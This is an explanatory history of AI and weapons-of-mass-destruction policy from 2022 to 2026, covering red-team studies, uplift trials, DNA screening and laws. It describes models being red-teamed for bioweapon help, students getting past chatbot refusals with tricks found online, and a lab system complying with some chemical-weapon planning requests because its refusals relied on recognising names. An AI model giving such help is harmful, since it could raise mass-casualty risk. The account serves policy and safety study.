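# How AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction became a policy priority, 2022–2026

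## The weapons, the worry and the policy tools

Officials usually class chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as weapons of mass destruction. The US Defense Department's definition, quoted in ATrain Education's *Bioterrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, covers those "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties". Between 2022 and 2026, governments and technology companies came to fear that artificial intelligence could help more people make such weapons. The fear started in a few research papers, and by late 2026 it had shaped executive orders, summit declarations, government testing programmes, companies' own rules and state laws.

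In a report that it made public in June 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security warned of attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). Much of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### Four kinds of weapon

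During the Cold War, "weapons of mass destruction" usually meant nuclear weapons alone. The wider grouping suits emergency planners, but it hides large differences in what each weapon requires and how many people it could kill.

A nuclear weapon can destroy the centre of a city. Building one requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only states have produced, through large industrial programmes. Because the material is the main obstacle, better information makes less difference here than it does for the other kinds of weapon. Maerli (2000) nonetheless complained in the *Nonproliferation Review* that the terrorism debate of the time gave nuclear weapons too little attention.

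A radiological weapon, or dirty bomb, is far cruder. It uses an ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material, as Domestic Preparedness explains. A small group might build one if it could get a suitable radioactive source, but ProtectUK, a British police advice service on terrorism, says such sources are hard to acquire and strictly controlled. The likely result is contamination and a long clean-up. Verdict, a technology news site, judges that a dirty bomb cannot kill on the scale of nuclear or biological weapons.

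Chemical weapons poison people directly, and the harm depends on how much an attacker can make and spread. Many of the ingredients have ordinary industrial uses, so governments cannot simply ban them. Gas killed around 100,000 people in the First World War, according to Verdict. The best-known attack by a private group came in 1995, when the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The sect had money, trained chemists and its own chemical plant.

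Biological weapons use either pathogens, which are bacteria, viruses and other agents that cause disease, or toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. A toxin harms only the people it reaches, but a contagious pathogen spreads from person to person, so even a small release can kill many people. The equipment for making these weapons is common in legitimate laboratories, but the necessary skill is scarce. States have built biological weapons, while Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed.

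The Tokyo attack set off an earlier round of alarm. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American figures predicted a mass-casualty CBRN attack by terrorists within five or ten years. None came in that time. These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust confident claims about when an attack will happen, but they are weaker evidence about whether the danger would stay low if AI made expertise easier to get.

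### From an idea to a release

Policy analysts usually divide making and using a biological weapon into steps. An attacker has to learn what to make and how (knowledge), choose a specific version (design), obtain materials and equipment (acquisition), make the agent and put it into usable form (production), and expose people to it (release). *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) groups these steps into a planning phase and a physical phase. An attacker can't infect anyone without carrying out the physical phase, and real projects return to earlier steps when experiments fail. Nelson and Rose warned in *Report launch* that without a calibrated understanding of where AI enters the process, people could overstate the threat or miss it.

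Chatbots help mostly with knowledge and with fixing problems during production. *AI and Biorisk*, Batalis's explainer on the tools of autumn 2023, found that chatbots could spare a beginner the work of tracking down sources and learning the jargon, though the beginner would still most likely attempt a known pathogen. An expert would gain little beyond saving some time. Batalis added that merely believing a chatbot makes the task easier could draw in people who had assumed it was beyond them, an effect that capability tests do not measure.

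Chatbots have improved a great deal since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

A biological design tool is an AI model that learns from biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological material. In 2023, according to Batalis, using one required both scientific and programming expertise, so these tools mainly extended what experts could do. Developers have since begun to attach chat interfaces to them. Researchers have also used one to generate a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. Many designs still fail when built. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards.

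Automated laboratories, also called self-driving or cloud laboratories, run experiments with little or no human involvement, so they could take over some of the manual work in production. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that somebody must still synthesise and test an AI-generated design to find out whether it works. Automated laboratories could shorten that stage, but there is much less evidence about their effect on novices than about the effect of chatbots.

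The possible effects, step by step, look like this:

| Step | Chatbot | Biological design tool | Automated laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Finds and explains published science | Little | Little |
| Design | Suggests ideas; may operate design tools for the user | Main effect: proposes new or altered biological material | Tests candidate designs faster |
| Acquisition | Explains what a project requires | Could produce sequences that screening software misses | Could spare the user from equipping a laboratory |
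| Production | Helps with troubleshooting | May reduce trial and error | Main effect: replaces some skilled handwork |
| Release | Little beyond general planning | Little | Little |

An attacker has to complete every stage in the table, so *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) urged analysts to study the whole chain, including access to materials and laboratories, instead of testing only a model's knowledge. Governments can therefore intervene at several points. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* identifies two choke points: safeguards on AI models, and nucleic acid synthesis screening, in which sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA check each order and customer. Most of the policies in this history target one or the other.

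### Uplift, marginal risk and tacit knowledge

In weapons policy, "uplift" means how much more capable of causing harm a person is with an AI system than without it. For example, if a beginner with a cookbook and an internet connection bakes ten loaves of bread and three rise, and another beginner who also has a chatbot bakes ten and four rise, the uplift is one loaf.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what search engines, textbooks and other existing tools already allow. For example, a chatbot that repeats the bread recipe on a flour packet adds nothing. Neither the packet nor the chatbot can fully convey how dough feels when it is ready, because that is tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by doing.

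Much of the argument over AI and weapons is about these three ideas. Testing a model on its own shows what it can answer, but measuring uplift requires comparing people who use the model with people who don't. Two studies from February 2026 made this comparison and got very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

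*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory study from the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without instruction on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did tend to get further through the intermediate steps. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

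A gap between results on screen and results in the laboratory is to be expected if the work depends on tacit knowledge. But the laboratory result is less reassuring than it first appears. So few people finished that the trial could not detect a moderate effect. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which stronger ones have since replaced.

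Trials like this are also scarce because studying real weapons work could break national security law or the weapons treaties. Researchers use harmless tasks instead, and then have to argue about how well those tasks represent the real work.

### The rules before 2022

Treaties banned making biological and chemical weapons long before chatbots could answer questions about them. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Both bind states, and nearly every state has joined. Both define the banned weapons by purpose rather than by a fixed list, so they also cover weapons designed with the help of software. Only the chemical treaty has an inspectorate, which is based in The Hague.

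National rules supplement the treaties. They cover biosafety, which guards against accidents, and biosecurity, which guards against deliberate misuse. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program requires anyone who possesses, uses or transfers certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register, regardless of who funds the work. Batalis points out that the other main federal mechanisms for overseeing biological research apply only to federally funded work. A privately funded laboratory working with a pathogen or toxin the program doesn't cover could therefore fall outside nearly all federal oversight.

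DNA suppliers screened orders voluntarily. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins in 2002, when scientists in New York showed that they could make poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. Four years later a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to buy a short, harmless fragment of the smallpox genome by post. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen both orders and customers. The US health department issued guidance in 2010 that had no legal force, even for scientists on federal grants, but a 2015 review found that most companies followed it. Some critics doubted that cheap DNA had changed the threat much, because making a weapon still required tacit knowledge, and people raised the same objection about chatbots a decade later.

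None of these rules placed a duty on the developer of an AI model.

### Who each instrument binds

Testimony to a legislature binds nobody. It puts a warning on the public record, and legislators can act on it or let it lie.

An executive order binds federal agencies, but it reaches companies and universities indirectly, through powers that Congress has already granted or conditions on federal money. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used both. It also told agencies to write reports, and Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024) traces the Homeland Security study to it. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office, came out of the same order and made screening a condition of federal research funding. A later president can undo all this by signing a new order. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework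 for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, now carries a notice that agencies will revise or replace the framework under a May 2025 order. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the successor policy of November 2026 has stronger penalties, but it still leaves out privately funded buyers and can be revised by another administration.

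A declaration records what the governments that sign it say they intend. No court enforces it.

A testing agreement is a voluntary arrangement between an AI company and an AI safety institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. It covers only the company that signs it. These institutes include Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The usual aim is pre-deployment testing, in which the maker or an outside body evaluates a model before release. This includes red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to get harmful behaviour out of a system to find its weaknesses.

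A safety framework is a company's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. It commits only the company that wrote it, and that company can change it. Frameworks have still had practical effects. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models because of possible chemical or biological misuse, and OpenAI and Anthropic did so without firm evidence that their models had reached the capability level that required them. Such protections work poorly for open-weight models. Once the developer publishes the trained parameters, anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it.

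A statute binds everyone within its scope and stays in force until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. Legislators therefore have to specify which models it covers. Several have set the threshold by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They must also specify which dangers it covers, and they usually list weapons alongside cyberattacks and loss of control, the risk that AI systems act outside human direction and nobody can correct them. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of November 2026, Congress had enacted no law establishing broad regulatory authority over AI. The binding American statutes in this history come from the states.

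Even the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have asked for legislation on DNA orders, by signing the open letter that accompanies FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

### Timeline, 2022 to November 2026

- March 2022: Researchers report that a drug-discovery model proposes toxic molecules once they reverse its aim.
- July 2023: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns a US Senate subcommittee about AI and biological weapons.
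- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- 1 November 2023: Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England issue a joint declaration on AI risks.
- 29 April 2024: The White House publishes its DNA screening framework.
- 29 September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes the 2023 order.
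- 5 May 2025: President Trump orders agencies to revise or replace the screening framework.
- 22 May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under stricter weapons safeguards.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a law on frontier AI.
- June 2026: AI company heads and scientists call on Congress to make DNA screening mandatory.
- July 2026: The White House issues a policy on high-risk life sciences research.
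- 5 November 2026: The White House issues a new national policy on DNA screening.

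## The demonstrations of 2022 and 2023 that alarmed officials

Between March 2022 and July 2023, six pieces of work made the early public case that AI could help people build chemical or biological weapons. Two concerned chemistry, three concerned biology, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 covered both. The evidence ranged from an overnight computer experiment to months of confidential testing. What reached the White House included a box of test tubes.

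### A drug-discovery model in reverse

Every two years Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invites scientists and disarmament experts to discuss research that might affect the weapons treaties. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden et al., 2022) describes the conferences as an exchange between science, arms control and international security. For the 2021 meeting, the organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to explain how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's scientists later wrote that they had never considered this before.

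The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them using other models' predictions. Normally a molecule gains points for acting on a chosen target in the body and loses points for being toxic. About two weeks before the conference, the chief executive, Sean Ekins, e-mailed his colleague Fabio Urbina to suggest a test based on VX, a nerve agent that kills in tiny amounts. The team changed the scoring so that toxicity earned points too.

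In less than six hours the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included VX and other known chemical weapons, although the training data contained none. The scoring model predicted that many of the unfamiliar molecules would be more toxic than any publicly known agent, but the company made none of the molecules. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the job ran on a 2015 Mac, and Urbina found its close resemblance to ordinary work "a little surreal."

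Urbina and Ekins published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 with Filippa Lentzos, a social scientist who studies biological threats, and Cédric Invernizzi, an arms-control specialist at Spiez. Chemists disagreed about the value of the list.

Some readers doubted the predictions. A drug designer commenting on *Dual use of artificial intelligence powered drug discovery*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, wrote that such models are good at finding close relatives of known drugs but much worse at finding stronger ones, because that search leaves the chemistry the models learned from. States had also studied nerve agents intensively for decades, often in secret, so the commenter expected few of the new molecules to be stronger than the best existing agents. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* responded "Well, maybe" to the paper's phrase "likely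 deadly molecules."

Other chemists pointed to the difficulty of making a chemical after it has been designed. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, Margaret Kosal, who studies weapons and technology at Georgia Tech, said that turning a predicted structure into a real chemical still takes skilled chemists, engineers and suitable materials. She added that this is harder for a new chemical, because nobody has studied its properties. The novelty that made the paper famous would therefore hinder most attackers. VX and sarin are already deadly enough, and an attacker who can't make either gains little from a list of alternatives.

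*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer drug design, defends the paper on narrower grounds. It argues that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a medical tool, and that this matters whether or not the particular molecules would have worked. That reading is more defensible, though the company had a head start because it was already working on a project about nerve agents and pesticides, funded by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon office that deals with weapons of mass destruction. Ekins (2024), in *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*, also reported that all the designs fell within the existing schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the software had not found a way around the treaty.

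Nerve agents are so lethal that even a small effect from AI might matter. In *The Sarin shortcut*, Jogalekar (2025) noted that lone attackers had mostly tried cruder poisons such as ricin, and argued that AI made nerve agents "marginally but consequentially more probable".

The paper reached officials almost at once. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a talk to the US National Academies, Ekins listed who had contacted the company, starting with the White House science office and the National Security Council in March 2022. That summer, invitations came from the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, and from the chemical weapons treaty's inspectorate in The Hague. The FBI also telephoned the company. Security lawyers read about the paper in Lawfare, which wrote that the model "predictively creates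 many new substances that are even worse than VX" before quoting the paper's more careful wording.

Spiez had approved the text before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers had cut further details. Ekins still came to doubt whether the paper should have been published. He raised the question with the academies after telling them that publication had drawn more attention to misuse.

### Language models as chemistry assistants

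Unlike MegaSyn, which was a tool for specialists, a chatbot would answer anyone. Late in 2022, AI companies were already asking outside experts what dangerous information their unreleased models might reveal.

OpenAI published some results of its weapons testing in March 2023 in the system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks and safeguards. More than 50 outside experts had tested early versions in many fields. Those who tested for weapons risks put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, without making it less accurate. They judged the model most useful to people without scientific training, since it could gather scattered public information and explain it. It could also comment on a user's plans for obtaining materials.

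The testers also found that GPT-4 made factual errors and gave impractical or vague answers, and they could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough by itself to let someone build a weapon. The comparison with search engines was the right one because it bears directly on marginal risk. But OpenAI did not say in the card how many people took part or how many questions they asked, so outsiders could not judge how reliable the time savings were.

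A month later, Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight and Gabe Gomes of Carnegie Mellon University went further by giving language models tools. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023) described a system built around GPT-4 that could search the web, read equipment manuals, write code and send instructions to laboratory machines. Given a short request in plain English, it planned and ran some standard, harmless reactions.

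The researchers then asked the system to plan how to make illegal drugs and known chemical weapons, but did not have it carry out the plans. It complied with four of the 11 requests and refused seven, five of them only after looking up the substance. The researchers took this as a sign that its refusals depended on recognising a substance's name, which a user could disguise.

Eleven requests are too few to estimate a refusal rate for any wider set of chemicals. The system's ability to produce a plan also does not show that the plan would work, or that a beginner could have set up the equipment. The more lasting finding was that a language model could link planning to physical experiments, which brought automated laboratories into the debate about chatbots. In June, an MIT group cited the paper in the biosecurity literature.

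### An hour in a classroom, and a distinction

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of whether chatbots could help people with no scientific background cause a pandemic. In a session of an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future, non-scientist students and instructors split into three groups of three or four. Each group spent an hour questioning GPT-4, its predecessor and several rival chatbots about how someone might choose and obtain a dangerous virus.

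By the end the chatbots had named four potential pandemic pathogens, outlined how scientists produce them, pointed to published protocols and suggested ways to get the necessary DNA and laboratory help. Two of the four pathogens came up in all three groups. Two groups used tricks they found online to get past occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals.

The class had no control group. Every group had chatbots, and students could also use search engines on their own devices, so nobody could tell whether students with only a search engine would have found the same papers in an hour. The students were also unusual beginners, because experts had already lectured them about biological risks. They did not record their prompts in detail or repeat them systematically, and the paper drew on what each group reported at the end.

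Soice and colleagues called the session "a qualitative classroom exercise" and thought none of the four viruses especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic. Smallpox would certainly cause one if released, but they judged that non-scientists could not make it, and the chatbots had missed a requirement that makes the task even harder. They doubted that the other three would spread well enough. Yet they predicted in the paper's abstract that once scientists have credibly identified a pandemic agent, language models will make it widely accessible, including to people with little laboratory experience. The hour-long exercise can't support that prediction, because no student tried the laboratory work.

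The paper recommended that outside experts test every new language model larger than GPT-3 before its public release, and that sellers screen all synthetic DNA. It also proposed removing the most dangerous papers from training data, which it estimated made up less than 1% of the publications in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. The senior researcher, the genetic engineer Kevin Esvelt, had warned about synthetic biology for years and was affiliated with the SecureDNA Foundation, which promotes a system for screening DNA orders.

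The same month, Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, distinguished the risks of language models from those of biological design tools in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). Language models give more people access to what experts can already do, while design tools extend what experts can do and might eventually allow them to make pathogens worse than any found in nature. Sandbrink argued that if a language model could operate a design tool for its user, the two effects would combine and more people could cause the worst outcomes.

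This argument was a prediction about where the technology was heading and was not based on an experiment. It was useful because it showed that a single test or rule would miss part of the problem. For instance, testing whether a chatbot helps beginners doesn't measure how much a design tool helps a trained biologist. Only a few companies could afford to train the largest language models, so governments could find those companies relatively easily, but Sandbrink pointed out that much smaller groups could adapt the models for specialised work.

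### The box at the White House

The most detailed testing of the period took place largely in private. Early in 2023 Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to find out whether its chatbot Claude could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) says that experts spent more than 150 hours over six months testing a version of the model without the monitoring that covered the public one.

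Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon's head and a former United Nations weapons inspector, later described the method to the US Senate in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023). He said his team wrote several dozen questions covering every stage from choosing an agent to carrying out an attack. They asked each question at least ten times because a chatbot can give a different answer each time. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they got almost every question right at least some of the time. One tester, who had done postdoctoral research on a virus capable of causing a pandemic, judged that the models could help with common laboratory problems at a level of expertise similar to the tester's own.

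Gryphon also asked older and newer versions of the models more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and the older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a study a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and that one a year later might find models that could truly help an attacker. This trend was better evidence than any single alarming answer, though it covered only a short period and measured only answers to questions.

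Anthropic judged that Claude could speed up an attacker's work compared with the internet alone, but that the effect was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It feared serious risks within two or three years. Yet the same post listed comparing models with search engines among the experiments still to run. In December Casagrande told the Senate that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison, and that a small trial with the research institute RAND had produced mixed early results.

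Casagrande warned White House officials about AI-made bioweapons in April 2023. According to Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, he carried a small black box into a secure building beside the White House. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly. A chatbot had supplied the recipe, and Anthropic had left Casagrande free to brief the government.

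Journalists disagree about which chatbot was used. Chemjobber's *Biological weapons from AI?* (2024) reproduces a longer extract from the Bloomberg report, in which Claude suggests the pathogen and Esvelt buys the DNA at Casagrande's request. In the New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Esvelt consults ChatGPT and packs the box himself for a colleague to take to the meeting. The contents are unassembled in both accounts.

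Ordering the right DNA is a real step towards making a virus, though the hard laboratory work still lay ahead. Chemjobber, a blogger who writes about the chemical industry, thought the officials had been easy to fool, and went too far in comparing the DNA to a raw steak or a strawberry plant. But the purchase was a weak test of what a terrorist could buy, because the customer was an MIT professor with an obvious professional reason to order DNA. The box was evidence that the materials were on sale and that a chatbot could point to them, but it didn't establish whether a beginner would get further with a chatbot than with a library.

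### How far the warnings travelled

In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew on the Gryphon findings in testimony to Congress that The Washington Times (2023) reported as a warning about the spread of bioweapons. Anthropic published a short account of the findings the next day. In November Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions".

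Specialists in biological weapons were less convinced. For *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, Matsakis (2023) interviewed Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had talked to former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said each stage of a bioweapons project had needed different, highly trained people, and a model could not replace their practical skill. Matsakis noticed that AI researchers writing about the danger rarely mentioned these objections. Casagrande replied that the models were improving extremely fast and already had more scientific knowledge than he had expected.

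The warnings also came from fewer people than it might have seemed. Esvelt conceived the MIT exercise and supplied the contents of the box. Casagrande led the tests of Claude, briefed the White House and worked with RAND on its trial. An official who heard from an MIT laboratory, an AI company and a former weapons inspector could easily have mistaken their overlapping evidence for three independent warnings.

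The demonstrations' influence did not match the quality of their evidence. Gryphon used the most careful method, but only summaries of its results were public. The MIT exercise had one of the weakest designs, but it was public in full, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* was still citing it in December 2024. The box showed the least about what AI added, yet Hersman and Nelson (2026) opened *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* with it almost three years later.

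Together, the demonstrations gave governments good reason to test models and tighten checks on DNA orders, since both steps make sense even when the size of a danger is uncertain. They did not show that chatbots had made an attack more likely. Researchers published the first controlled comparisons in 2024, after President Biden had signed his executive order and 28 countries had endorsed the declaration at Bletchley Park.

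## Why biology became the leading example of AI danger

By September 2025, every safety framework that a frontier AI company had released referred to biological risk, although chatbots can answer questions about tax law as readily as about viruses. Anthropic conceded in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that this was "not necessarily intuitive". Some explanations for the focus on biology point to the weapons themselves, and others to Washington's interests, the sources of research funding, or what the companies stood to gain.

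### Contagion, skill and motive

Anthropic said it focused on biology partly because pathogens can spread from person to person. It also said that cheaper DNA synthesis, ready-made kits and common laboratory equipment had made materials less of an obstacle, so a tool that supplied know-how might matter more.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that mass killing takes both the wish and the ability, and that few people have both, because someone able to make a plague agent usually has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. He feared that an AI model could guide an ordinary, angry person through the work. He considered cyberattacks a lesser danger, although AI-led ones had already happened, because they kill far fewer people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

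Biology would not rank first if the ranking were based on past attacks. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Aum Shinrikyo killed more people with nerve agent, a chemical weapon. The United States also produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and almost none of them attack anyone. Biology is therefore the leading example because of how bad the worst case could be. Steph Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks, too few to show whether a lack of knowledge or something else has held people back. Amodei thought the best objection to his view was that people who are able to carry out an attack rarely want to, but he called this flimsy protection because a single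 attacker would be enough.

COVID-19 had just shown how much harm a contagious disease can do, which probably made the warnings easier to believe, but there is little direct evidence of its influence. Anthropic did not mention the pandemic in its 2025 explanation, and the belief that biological weapons are easy to make is much older. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a researcher at George Mason University, traced that belief to American intelligence statements of the mid-1980s, which officials of both parties kept repeating (Hear This Idea podcast, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*). She thought they were reasoning from nuclear weapons, where the main barrier is getting materials and equipment. Those needed for biological weapons are sold openly, so they concluded that the weapons must be easy to make. Few people had the experience to correct them, because the United States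 had ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969.

### Why chemical and nuclear weapons stayed behind

The first famous demonstration, the reversed drug-discovery model of 2022, was about chemical weapons. OpenAI's safety rules of December 2023, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, still put chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats in one category. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* kept chemical and biological threats together but moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research. Within the shared category, OpenAI decided to prioritize biological tests and apply the results to chemical threats too, because a biological attack could be worse.

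Chemical weapons were a less prominent example than biological weapons because they could do less harm. Nuclear weapons were less prominent because bomb material is scarce, which leaves a chatbot less to contribute. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley added that a biological programme mainly lacks expertise, while a nuclear programme has to acquire scarce expertise as well as the material.

Secrecy would also have made nuclear weapons a lower priority for OpenAI, which tracks a danger closely only if it can measure it. A company can hire virologists to write test questions, but for nuclear weapons OpenAI planned to consult the US government, citing "the complexity of classified information handling". The scarcity of nuclear material would have had the same effect, and nothing in OpenAI's rules shows which mattered more.

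### The de-skilling objection

The case for treating biology as the leading example of AI danger assumes that an AI model can supply the knowledge attackers lack. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* challenged that assumption. She pointed out that people had already credited synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR with "de-skilling", or removing the need for expertise.

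Her main evidence comes from the Soviet programme. Scientists in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent a sample and detailed instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not make the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. Even with their help, adapting the process to the new site took three more years, for a total of five, and the finished weapon differed from the original. At Vector, another Soviet facility, leading virologists spent about five years learning weapons work from experienced weapons scientists.

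Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as laboratory tips that someone could write down. It also includes knowledge that individuals don't know they have, knowledge that a team loses when it breaks up, and knowledge that lies in how an organisation runs its work. Secret groups have particular trouble building tacit knowledge because hiding a programme means keeping its members apart. Olvera likewise argued in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship.

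Chatbots add another difficulty, because a beginner who needs their advice can't tell when it is wrong. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues offers some support for this. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told The Economist for *Bio hazards* (2026) that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers. Participants who relied heavily on them did no better than those who used them sparingly.

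Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, replied that models can put into words what technical success requires. They cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and reported that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a difficult stage of virus work. The Norwegian case barely weakens Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, because it depends partly on living agents being far less predictable than chemicals. The guidance is more troubling, but it is still written knowledge, which she considers insufficient.

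Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models on virology, questioned the idea of tacit knowledge. He suggested to Transformer that people call knowledge tacit when they need years of experience to hold all its scattered pieces in their heads, and that a language model can hold them all. Lalitha Sundaram, a Cambridge researcher who thinks analysts have often overlooked tacit knowledge, also expects interactive training and automation to erode some of it.

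Anthropic based its own reply on a small laboratory pilot in 2024. The company saw no sign that Claude helped, but all eight participants, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a bottleneck than many people thought. A pilot with eight people doing fairly basic tasks can't settle that question, and if beginners can do the work without AI, that is a reason to worry more about biology than about chatbots.

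Both sides agree that knowledge is the main barrier to making a biological weapon, but they disagree about whether an AI model can pass on the kind required. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, untrained people working alone are not the ones to worry about. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were already more worried about people with expertise. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepted in the podcast that a trained biologist would start much further ahead, and she did not rule out that AI could someday contribute to a weapon. Her objection therefore weakens the usual story about novices more than the case for monitoring biology.

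### A danger that suited Washington

Bioterrorism was easier for officials to worry about than AI escaping human control, because it required only a malicious person with a better tool, rather than software that might pursue its own goals. The government also already had agencies to deal with such people, and Congress had argued about dangerous information before. Matsakis recalled that Senator Dianne Feinstein tried to outlaw bomb recipes on the internet in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing.

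The subject could attract support from both parties. Senators Ed Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, announced a bill on AI and health security in 2023. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, worked together on DNA screening early in 2026. Mitt Romney, a Republican, said testimony in September 2023 had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

Biology is also well suited to written exams. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory problems. Experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models score between 55% and 61%. *Bio hazards* reports that results like these influenced the companies' decisions to add safeguards, which is fairly direct evidence that the ability to measure models' skills in biology mattered. But written exams tend to cover the parts of weapons work that can be put into questions. Götting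 said researchers understood the operational side less well, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complained that most assessments stop at the early stages, before anyone has to turn an agent into a weapon.

These advantages favored the same choice as the case on the merits, so an official who feared a pandemic and one who wanted a problem that existing agencies could handle would both have chosen biology.

### Fellowships, grants and RAND

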